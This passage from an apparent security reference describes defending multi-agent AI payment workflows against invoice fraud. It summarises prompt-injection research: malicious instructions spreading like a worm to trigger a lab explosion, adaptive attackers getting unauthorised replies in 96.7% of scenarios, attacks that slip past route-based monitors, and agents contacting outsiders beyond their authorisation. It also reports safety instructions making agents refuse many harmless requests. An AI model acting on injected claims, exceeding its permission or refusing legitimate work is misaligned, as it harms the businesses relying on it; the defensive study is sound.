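Paul and Nandy's anomaly detector uses a map of which agents normally send messages to which others. A separate monitoring agent, which can read messages but not send them, looks for unexpected recipients, unusual volumes or content, and steps in the wrong order. Attacks on the orchestrator's coordination fell from 28% to 4.5%. The detector was much less effective against the other groups of attacks, which needn't change the route messages take.

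It would have difficulty detecting invoice fraud, because a false invoice passes through the same agents in the same order as a genuine one. *When Embedding-Based Defenses Fail* (Zhang, Zheng and Chen, 2026) showed that detectors judging message content also depend on malicious messages looking different from ordinary ones, and fail when an attacker removes that difference.

The detector runs alongside the workflow, so it adds no delay, but a payment may go through before anyone reads the alert. Paul and Nandy don't report how often it raises false alarms.

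### When suspicious agents stop cooperating

A company could also make its agents more suspicious of one another. *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, 2025), from the AAAI artificial intelligence conference, was an early study of this approach. It used OpenAI models from 2024, so its rates are now mainly of historical interest, but it also measured how each defence affected cooperation.

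Peigné and colleagues tested two kinds of defence in a simulated chemistry laboratory run by seven agents. They sent a malicious instruction to one agent to see whether it would spread and lead another agent to make the laboratory's robot cause an explosion. The instruction moved from agent to agent like a computer worm, although agents usually reworded it instead of copying it. One defence was a general safety instruction. The other, which they called a vaccine, was a false memory of having safely handled a different malicious message. Each defence had a version that told agents only to refuse and a version that also told them to warn others.

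In a separate experiment, they asked agents to carry out harmless but unusual requests. The table gives averages over five models.

| Defence | Runs without an explosion | Unusual harmless requests accepted |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Instruction to refuse | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Instruction to refuse and warn | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Vaccine: refusal | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Vaccine: refusal and warning | 90.0% | 87.6% |

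The safety instructions made agents reject many harmless requests. With either instruction, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o never let the explosion happen, but its acceptance of harmless requests fell from 92% to 26% or less. A company's payment agent that behaved this way might refuse a legitimate rush payment to a new supplier.

The vaccines protected the laboratory about as well without that loss of cooperation, so the "tax" in the title can be avoided. But the researchers tested only one kind of sabotage, with 12 attack texts. They also measured cooperation by whether individual agents accepted odd requests, which is a narrow measure of how well a team works.

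### Might agents always be vulnerable?

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, argue that better filters and training can't fully solve prompt injection. They draw on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy in which whether a disclosure is proper depends on who shares what with whom, and on what terms. They apply the theory to actions as well. For example, if a request for a travel refund says the head of department has approved it, whether granting the refund is proper depends on whether that is true.

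The argument has three premises. Whether an action is appropriate can depend on facts outside the message. A useful agent must sometimes act on claims about such facts. And an attacker can sometimes make a false claim that the agent can't distinguish from a true one using the evidence it has.

Suppose an agent receives identical information in a genuine case and a fraudulent one, and acts on it with probability $p$. It must use the same $p$ in both cases, so

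$$P(\text{acts in the fraudulent case})+P(\text{refuses in the genuine case})=p+(1-p)=1.$$

An agent that always refuses avoids the fraud but blocks every genuine request of this kind. Training can change $p$, but the two error rates still add up to one.

To test filters, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in one clause. Only one email in each pair claimed that someone had already authorised the assistant to reply. Two versions of Prompt Guard, a filter from Meta, scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the two kinds of email apart, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The test is deliberately hard, because nobody can tell from the email alone whether the user gave permission.

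Safety training did no better. When the user asked only for a summary, Llama 3.3 70B still replied to 54% of the emails that claimed authorisation, and SecAlign, a version of the model trained to resist injection, replied to 88%. In another collection, SecAlign reported 55% of the suspicious emails, while the original model reported 90%. This is one model in one setting, so it doesn't show that safety training usually backfires, but it does suggest that training against obvious injections may not teach a model to recognise whose permission counts.

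Claude Sonnet 4.6 replied to the unmodified emails in under 1% of cases. But when an attacker running on the same model revised the emails in response to the agent's answers, 96.7% of 150 scenarios ended with a reply that the user hadn't authorised. Most often, the agent had mistaken a sender's claim for its own user's words.

The best reply to the argument is in the paper's appendix. The theorem applies only if genuine and fraudulent cases look identical to the agent, and more verification can make them look different. If an employee phones the supplier on a known number, a false change of bank details no longer looks like a true one. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian answer that attackers can invent endless new contexts, while each method of verification covers only some of them. That is a serious problem for a general assistant that may do anything its user wants. A payment workflow involves far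 fewer kinds of decision, and a company can hold any payment it can't verify. The "always" in the title is therefore much less convincing for payments, although the extra safety requires phone calls and causes delays.

Stating the limits of an agent's permission more clearly also helps. In 100 further scenarios without an attacker, a colleague's email contained one request that the user had authorised and another, to contact an outsider, that the user had not. GPT-5.2 contacted the outsider in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user added that outside communication needed approval, the rates fell to 12%, 0% and 0%.

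### What a human approver needs to see

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) reports that 15 of 21 deployed agent systems ask users to approve individual actions. Their approval is an independent check only if the evidence they see comes from somewhere other than the agents under review. A request that reads "Pay the approved supplier invoice" gives users the agents' conclusion but no evidence to test it against.

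For the 48,200-euro invoice, the approver would need to see the account number the bank will receive, the number previously on file, and when and why it changed. The screen should also show that the new number came from an outside email and whether anyone has confirmed it with the supplier. Ordinary software has to take these details from the payment order and the company's records, because an agent's summary could leave out an important one.

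The approval must also apply to that exact payment. Ghosh notes that agents choose the names of their own tool calls, so a record that someone approved a call named "refund" doesn't prove what the call did. Current approval screens often don't show what a call will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that prompts showed users a command but not its effect on their files, and linked 31 of 290 problem reports to such uninformative prompts.

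A clear permission screen doesn't help if people don't read it. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, which fits "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The company was making the case for its own product. The testers also weren't risking their own code, so people may be more careful at work. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) reports similar behaviour in a small user study, where only 3 of 16 participants said they read such requests carefully and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them.

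Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found better but still uneven results among 113 people outside the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond its task. People who decided on every action let through 40% of the excessive ones. People who first set general rules let through 60%, mostly because they chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Not every approval was careless, since some of these actions looked useful, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight.

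Asking people to approve fewer, larger decisions might help. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. But people may reject a plan because they dislike the approach, so the gap doesn't prove they would spot an attack. An accounts department could require approval only for unusually large payments and changes to bank details, which would leave the clerk enough time to call the supplier.

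### The defences compared

The measured effects come from different tests, so they don't rank the defences.

| Defence | Attack stopped | Measured effect | Cost | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signing with provenance | Forged messages between agents | Success fell from 31% to 2.8% (Paul and Nandy) | 3 milliseconds per message; managing keys | A compromised sender can sign false claims |
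| Evidence attached to claims | False reports of tool results or approvals | 10 of 712 false messages accepted, against 643 with signatures alone (Ghosh) | A separate logging service; some honest messages left unproven | Outdated evidence; false facts from outside |
| Cleaning inputs and outputs | Recognisable instructions in outside text | Success fell from 43% to 9.5% (Paul and Nandy) | 12 milliseconds per message; 2.3% false alarms | False statements that contain no instruction |
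| Tool limits by role | Use of tools outside an agent's role | Success through tool results fell from 43% to 34% (Paul and Nandy) | Writing and updating the rules | Misuse of permitted tools |
| Anomaly detection | Unusual routes or sequences of messages | Success against the orchestrator fell from 28% to 4.5% (Paul and Nandy) | A monitoring agent; false alarms not reported | Attacks that follow the normal route |
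| Safety instructions | Spread of openly malicious instructions | Safe runs rose from 77% to 87–88% (Peigné and colleagues) | Acceptance of harmless requests fell from 87% to 52–61% | Depends on the model's judgement |
| Vaccines | Spread of openly malicious instructions | Safe runs rose from 77% to 83–90% (Peigné and colleagues) | No measured loss of cooperation | Tested on old models and one kind of sabotage |
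| Human approval | Actions that the approver recognises as wrong | 13.6% of dangerous commands caught (Anthropic); 60% of excessive actions blocked (Yan) | About 8 seconds per decision in Yan's study | Fatigue; screens that repeat the agents' account |

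## What rules should agents follow before acting on each other's messages?

NIST and OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security guidance, both advise companies to give agents secure identities and limited permissions. Their guidance is not binding, and NIST's is unfinished. The guidance also helps less when a correctly identified agent passes on a stranger's request, which is how the invoice workflow fails. The seven rules proposed below would block a change of bank details until an employee confirmed it with the supplier.

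### OWASP's list of agent risks

OWASP describes its Top 10 for Agentic Applications as a peer-reviewed framework developed with more than 100 experts. The list has no legal force, though a customer could write it into a contract.

Its seventh entry, ASI07, is "insecure inter-agent communication". Palo Alto Networks summarises this as a lack of encryption, authentication or "semantic validation", which means checking whether a message makes sense. If these protections are missing, an attacker can alter messages, change an agent's goal or replay an old message. Replay matters for payments because a signed request is still validly signed when someone resends it. Software can prevent this by putting a unique number in each request and accepting each number only once.

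Two security vendors list similar defences. Aikido recommends mutual TLS, signed messages, protection against replayed messages and authenticated discovery of other agents. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI07* also recommends fixing the protocol version in advance and using registries that certify agents with signed cards.

Most of these measures establish who sent a message. The fraudster's account number in the invoice workflow would pass all of them except perhaps semantic validation, which might also miss it because suppliers do sometimes change banks. A company therefore also needs the entries on hijacked goals (ASI01) and on identity and privilege abuse (ASI03). TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes ASI03 as agents reusing, escalating or leaking inherited access.

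*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) presents its list as a response to real incidents and names an example for six of the ten risks, but not for ASI07. The Grok theft five months later doesn't fit ASI07 neatly either, because the message really came from Grok's account.

### NIST's unfinished project

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence is planning a project to show how existing identity standards can apply to agents. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) lists five areas the project might cover: identifying agents, authorising them, linking them to the users they act for, logging their actions, and tracking where their prompts and data came from. The last is the most relevant to handoffs, because records of where prompts and data came from would help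 determine which actions an agent may take.

Booth and colleagues mostly raise questions in the paper. They ask how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, and how a company can limit an agent's permissions when it can't fully predict what the agent will need to do. Their three example uses are office work, security and software development, none of which is mainly about payments. They leave agents from untrusted outside sources for a possible later phase.

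The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI stands for "super intelligence"), links to a summary of the responses and still invites comments. It lists a draft project description as a future step.

NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post that draws on the comments, gives more direct advice. It warns against sharing credentials with agents, giving them long-lived keys or broad permissions, running them under a user's local account, and relying too heavily on human approval. It also points to three specifications that could help at a handoff:

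- Rich Authorization Requests let a program ask for a narrow permission, such as one payment of a stated amount, where an ordinary token might allow payments in general.
- Transaction Tokens, still in development, would carry information about authority through a chain of people and agents, so that each delegation can reduce it.
- AuthZEN gives software a standard way to ask a separate policy service whether to allow an action.

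Companies' systems may not yet support a named specification. The OpenID Foundation (2026), whose members work on identity systems, told NIST that agents and their users expect detailed results from infrastructure that is "still maturing in its use and deployment".

NIST (2026) has finalized one related document, its guidelines on protecting access tokens from theft and misuse. *CISA and NIST Issue Guidance to Protect Cloud Identity Tokens* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that NIST issued them with the US cybersecurity agency CISA. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, has published its own guidance, *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026). The most recent NIST document is a second blog post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

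| Date | Document | Status | Binding on private companies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 December 2025 | OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications | Published | No |
| 5 February 2026 | NIST concept paper on agent identity | Draft; formal comments closed 2 April | No |
| 20 March 2026 | Coalition for Secure AI guidance | Version 1.0 | No |
| 27 August 2026 | NIST post on identity foundations | Blog post | No |
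| 15 September 2026 | NIST guidelines on protecting tokens | Final | No |
| 27 October 2026 | NIST post on design tenets | Blog post | No |

### Seven proposed rules

The following rules are this reference's own proposal, and neither OWASP nor NIST has endorsed them as a set. Ordinary software outside the language model has to enforce them.

| Rule | Existing standard that could carry it | Main cost |
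|---|---|---|
| 1. Each agent has its own identity, never a borrowed human account | SPIFFE and OAuth | Issuing and renewing credentials |
| 2. Messages separate instructions from data | A2A can carry structured data, but doesn't keep it from the model | Less flexible agents |
| 3. Provenance survives every handoff | No established standard for individual values | Software that tracks each value |
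| 4. Authority can shrink but not grow along a chain | OAuth token exchange; Rich Authorization Requests | Defining permissions for each task |
| 5. The agent that acts checks authorisation afresh | A2A's authorisation checks; AuthZEN | A policy service that must stay available |
| 6. Someone confirms changes to payment details through a separate channel | Accounting procedure; a signed mandate could record the result | Staff time and later payments |
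| 7. Every action leads back to an answerable person | OAuth delegation tokens; logs | Keeping records and assigning owners |

### Rule 1: an identity for each agent

In Google's repository, one agent could start a more powerful one because the first agent posted from an ordinary user account and so passed the check for trusted contributors.

*An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* (Bradshaw, 2026) describes a hypothetical failure closer to the invoice workflow. A team in a hurry runs a procurement agent on an existing service account (a login meant for software) with broad purchasing permissions. The agent changes suppliers' bank details during a data "fix", and the finance system approves the changes automatically. Sharing a software account causes the same trouble here as sharing a person's, so agents shouldn't borrow other programs' accounts either.

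Borrowing an employee's account limits an agent to what that employee can do, but employees often have far more access than a single task needs, as the administrator did in the ServiceNow demonstration. An agent with its own identity can still act for an employee, using a token that names both, and the company can restrict it to actions that both are allowed to take. The company can also shut the agent out without locking out the employee.

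### Rule 2: instructions apart from data

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* showed why this rule is necessary. In its experiments, planted instructions got through only when agents pasted outside text into their requests.

Companies could use the existing A2A message format, which can hold structured data as well as free text. They would need to add software at the receiving end that withholds the data from the model that chooses the actions.

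The most serious objection is the loss of useful work, which was considerable in those experiments even for the strongest models. But the benchmark tasks were more varied than paying invoices. A payment request needs a supplier number, an invoice number and an amount, and ordinary software can check all three. A company can leave open-ended reading to agents that have no control over money, and require fixed forms for requests to the agents that do. An employee will have to handle the unusual invoices that don't fit the form.

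### Rule 3: provenance at every handoff

Grok's reply to the attacker contained a payment order but didn't show that a stranger had supplied it. A record of the source would have given Bankrbot's software a reason to refuse. Similarly, if an agent copies an account number from an email into a supplier's record, noting the source would give the next agent a reason to refuse to use it.

Access tokens don't solve this problem, because they only describe the programs and people in a chain of requests. The company needs a record that stays attached to the account number when an agent summarises the email or passes the number on. NIST is interested in tracking data flows and could issue guidance on this, but for now companies have to build these records into their own software.

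In a large system, labels can spread until nearly everything counts as untrusted, and employees then learn to override them. A payment workflow can avoid much of this problem by labelling only the account number, the supplier's contact details and the amount, because these values determine where money goes. The label should stay on after someone confirms the account number. The software would add the confirmation to the record and keep the email as the original source.

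### Rule 4: authority that only shrinks

Suppose $P_1$ is the set of actions that an accounts clerk allows for a task, and $P_2$ to $P_n$ are the sets that each agent in the chain may take for it. The last agent may then take only the actions that appear in every set:

$$P_{\text{chain}}=P_1\cap P_2\cap\cdots\cap P_n.$$

If the email agent may only propose a change of bank details, the procurement agent can't use its own wider permissions to make the change at the email agent's request. Google's pair of agents had no such limit.

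Under this rule, an email agent with no permission to pay can still report that an invoice has arrived, and that report can prompt a payment without authorizing it. The authority can come from an approved purchase order and an employee's standing approval to pay matching invoices to the supplier's confirmed account. The payment agent's software has to find both before it pays. This is close to Hardy's remedy for the confused deputy.

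The first permission also has to be narrow. In the ServiceNow demonstration, the administrator could read the restricted ticket, so passing on all of the administrator's access would have allowed the attack even under this rule. A narrow permission would have covered only the one ticket the administrator had asked for help with.

### Rule 5: a fresh check before acting

In Amazon's sample application, the solar panel agent opened a false refund ticket because the supervisor had passed on the request. Under this rule, the agent's software would have checked whether it was allowed to open refund tickets at all. Version 1.0 of A2A already requires an authorisation check on every operation, and AuthZEN could connect the agent to the company's policy service. If that service fails, payments have to stop, so the company needs to keep it reliable.

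Repeating a check doesn't help if both checks use the same false information, as with the manufacturer's altered master file. The payment agent's software should therefore consult a record that the requesting agents can't edit. It should also check immediately before paying, since an employee may have withdrawn approval after the procurement agent sent its request.

### Rule 6: a separate channel for payment details

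When a message says a supplier has changed banks, an employee has to confirm it by calling the supplier on a number already on file. The frauds on Baltimore showed that no check inside the workflow can establish that the change is real.

The call puts a person back into a process that the company automated to save time. NIST warns against relying too heavily on human approval, so the call should cover only new or changed payment details, which are much rarer than payments. A company that spent 20 minutes on each of 60 changes a year would need 20 hours of staff time, which costs little compared with the average loss from business email compromise.

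### Rule 7: an answerable person

According to Bankr's founder, nobody at xAI was looking after Grok's wallet when the attacker took its tokens. Bradshaw recommends giving each agent a named sponsor, limiting its mandate and keeping evidence that holds up in an incident review. In an example from Forkast, the procurement director owns the procurement agent, and the company records the owner and the agent's permissions when it registers the agent.

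The log should identify the person responsible for each decision: the director who owns the agent, the clerk who started the morning's run and the employee who confirmed the account. Otherwise, someone like the clerk, who only started the run, could become a scapegoat. The owner also needs the power to stop the agent, because people shouldn't answer for an agent they can't control.

Detailed logs take work to maintain and may contain employees' personal information or suppliers' bank details. The company can reduce the risk of exposing this data by logging a reference to a document rather than its contents, and restricting access to the document.

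### A change of bank details under the rules

Suppose the supplier's invoice for 48,200 euros is due in ten days, and an email announces that the supplier has changed banks. The three agents and the staff would handle it as follows.

| Who | Receives | Checks | Refuses or escalates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email agent | The email | Its software checks that the message contains a supplier's name and an account number | Can propose a change but can't edit the supplier's record or request a payment |
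| Procurement agent | A "proposed change" form, with the account number stored separately and marked as coming from an outside email | Its software confirms that the email agent sent the form and may propose changes | Leaves the old account in place, puts the supplier's invoices on hold and escalates to the accounts clerk |
| Accounts clerk | Both account numbers, the original email and the phone number on file | Calls the supplier, after checking that nobody has recently changed the phone number | Rejects the change if the supplier denies it; keeps the hold if nobody answers |
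| Second employee | The clerk's record of the call | Compares the account that the supplier confirmed with the one on the form | Sends the change back to the clerk if they differ; otherwise activates the new account |
| Payment agent | The supplier number, invoice number and amount | Its software looks up the confirmed account, the purchase order and the current approval | Refuses if there is a hold, if any of these is missing, or if the company has already paid the invoice |

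The procurement agent never sends the payment agent an account number. The payment software takes the number from a record that only employees can change, using a separate program. If an injected instruction got past the first two agents, it could produce a false proposal or delay a genuine one, but it couldn't change where the money goes.

The clerk must be able to understand the request without reading the agents' conversation. SpruceID, a company that builds digital identity software, submitted *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026) to NIST. In a post about those comments, it argues that requests for greater permission should make sense out of context, so that a person can review them later. The clerk's screen should therefore show the facts in the table, taken from company records and the original email.

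If the supplier says it hasn't changed banks, the clerk rejects the proposal, lifts the hold and reports the attempted fraud. The payment agent then pays the old account. If the change is genuine, the second employee activates the new account and the payment goes there. Either way, the log records who confirmed which account and when.

The hold creates a new weakness, because anyone who can send a convincing email can delay a supplier's payment. The company could set a deadline, perhaps two days before the invoice is due, after which a manager must decide what to do if the clerk hasn't reached the supplier. Paying the old account is usually safer than paying an unconfirmed new one, but the payment may come back if the supplier has closed the old account.

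Some frauds would still succeed. A criminal who controlled the supplier's phone line could confirm the false account, and two dishonest employees could approve a false account together. Following the rules also doesn't confirm that the supplier delivered the goods, so the company still has to match the invoice with the order and the delivery record.

### When the agents belong to different companies

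A company can issue identities to its own agents and enforce its rules on all of them, but it has much less control over a supplier's agent. Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* points out that delegation works differently across organisational boundaries, and NIST has deferred work on outside agents from untrusted sources.

In the simplest arrangement, each company issues identities to its own agents and tells its trading partners which issuer to trust. The buyer must still decide what each supplier's agent may ask for. It might accept invoices and delivery dates but refuse requests to change a purchase order. The supplier is the authority on its own bank account, but only the buyer can authorise spending the buyer's money.

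A signed statement from the supplier could eventually replace some phone calls. The supplier's finance department would need to control the signing key, because a sales agent that reads outside email might sign a fraudster's account number. The buyer would also need to get the matching public key through a channel it already trusts, before it receives any request to change the account.

### Central registries and decentralised schemes

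Companies that have never dealt with each other need some other way to recognise each other's agents. In a central registry, an operator checks who runs an agent and publishes its identity. A buyer can look up the agent in one place, and the operator can mark it as withdrawn for everyone at once. This is especially useful for small companies that can't investigate each partner. Sotiropoulos and colleagues report that GoDaddy has put into production an agent naming service that OWASP's project proposed.

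The operator also becomes a gatekeeper. If it makes a mistake, is attacked or refuses to list a company, that affects everyone who relies on the registry. Registration doesn't prove honesty either. A registry that checked only company papers might have listed an agent from Rimasauskas's Latvian company.

Decentralised schemes let an organisation create its own identifier and control the keys for it. Other bodies can then issue signed credentials about the organisation, such as a bank's statement that it holds a certain account. SpruceID favours such portable credentials and a chain of delegation that leads back to a responsible legal person. In a comment to NIST, Bu recommended decentralised identifiers for open networks, to complement the standards companies use internally.

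No single operator can exclude an agent from such a scheme, and a company can change software providers without losing its identity. But each recipient has to decide whose credentials to trust, and withdrawing a credential works only if recipients check for withdrawals. A fraudster can also abandon an identifier with a bad reputation and easily create another.

The two approaches can be combined, since a registry can list decentralised identifiers and a registry operator can issue portable credentials. Long-standing partners may need neither, because they can exchange keys when they sign a contract. A registry is probably more useful for a first contact, and portable credentials are probably more useful for an agent that deals with many organisations. With either approach, the buyer should still confirm the supplier's bank account separately.

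### Who can revoke an agent's access

The company that issued an agent's identity can revoke it, and any company that receives the agent's requests can block them. Both powers are necessary because the issuer may be the first to learn that an attacker has stolen a key, while the recipient may be the first to see strange requests. If the credentials are short-lived, the issuer can also shut the agent out by not renewing them, even if the recipient never hears about the theft.

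Delegation makes it harder to revoke an agent's authority. A supplier's agent might pass work to a logistics company's agent, which then contacts the buyer. Infosys warns that a company can't revoke authority it can't locate. The buyer could therefore refuse requests from agents outside the agreed list, or require the supplier to name any company it passes authority to. NIST lists SCIM, a standard for managing accounts across systems, as one candidate for updating and revoking agents' identities.

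### Who bears the loss from a wrong payment

Paying a fraudster doesn't normally cancel the buyer's debt to the real supplier, so the buyer may have to pay twice unless a bank recovers the money. The outcome can depend on the contract, local law and whether the supplier was careless. NIST's concept paper covers accountability for agents' actions but not how companies should divide such losses.

Before connecting their agents, companies could agree on who would bear a loss. A reasonable term, also proposed here, is that the party that failed to carry out a check it had agreed to make would bear it.

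| What went wrong | Who would bear the loss |
|---|---|
| The buyer paid a new account without confirming it | Buyer |
| The buyer accepted a key after the supplier had reported it stolen | Buyer |
| The supplier knew of a stolen key but didn't report it within the agreed time | Supplier |
| The supplier's finance department confirmed a false account | Supplier |

This gives each side a reason to maintain the checks it controls, and the records required by rules 3 and 7 would help show which side failed. The term could still be unfair, because a large buyer might use its bargaining power to place most of the duties on a small supplier that couldn't survive the loss. A cap on the supplier's liability would reduce that danger. The contract also needs a term for losses that occur even though both sides did everything they had agreed to. That term could, for example, split the loss or require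 one side to insure against it.
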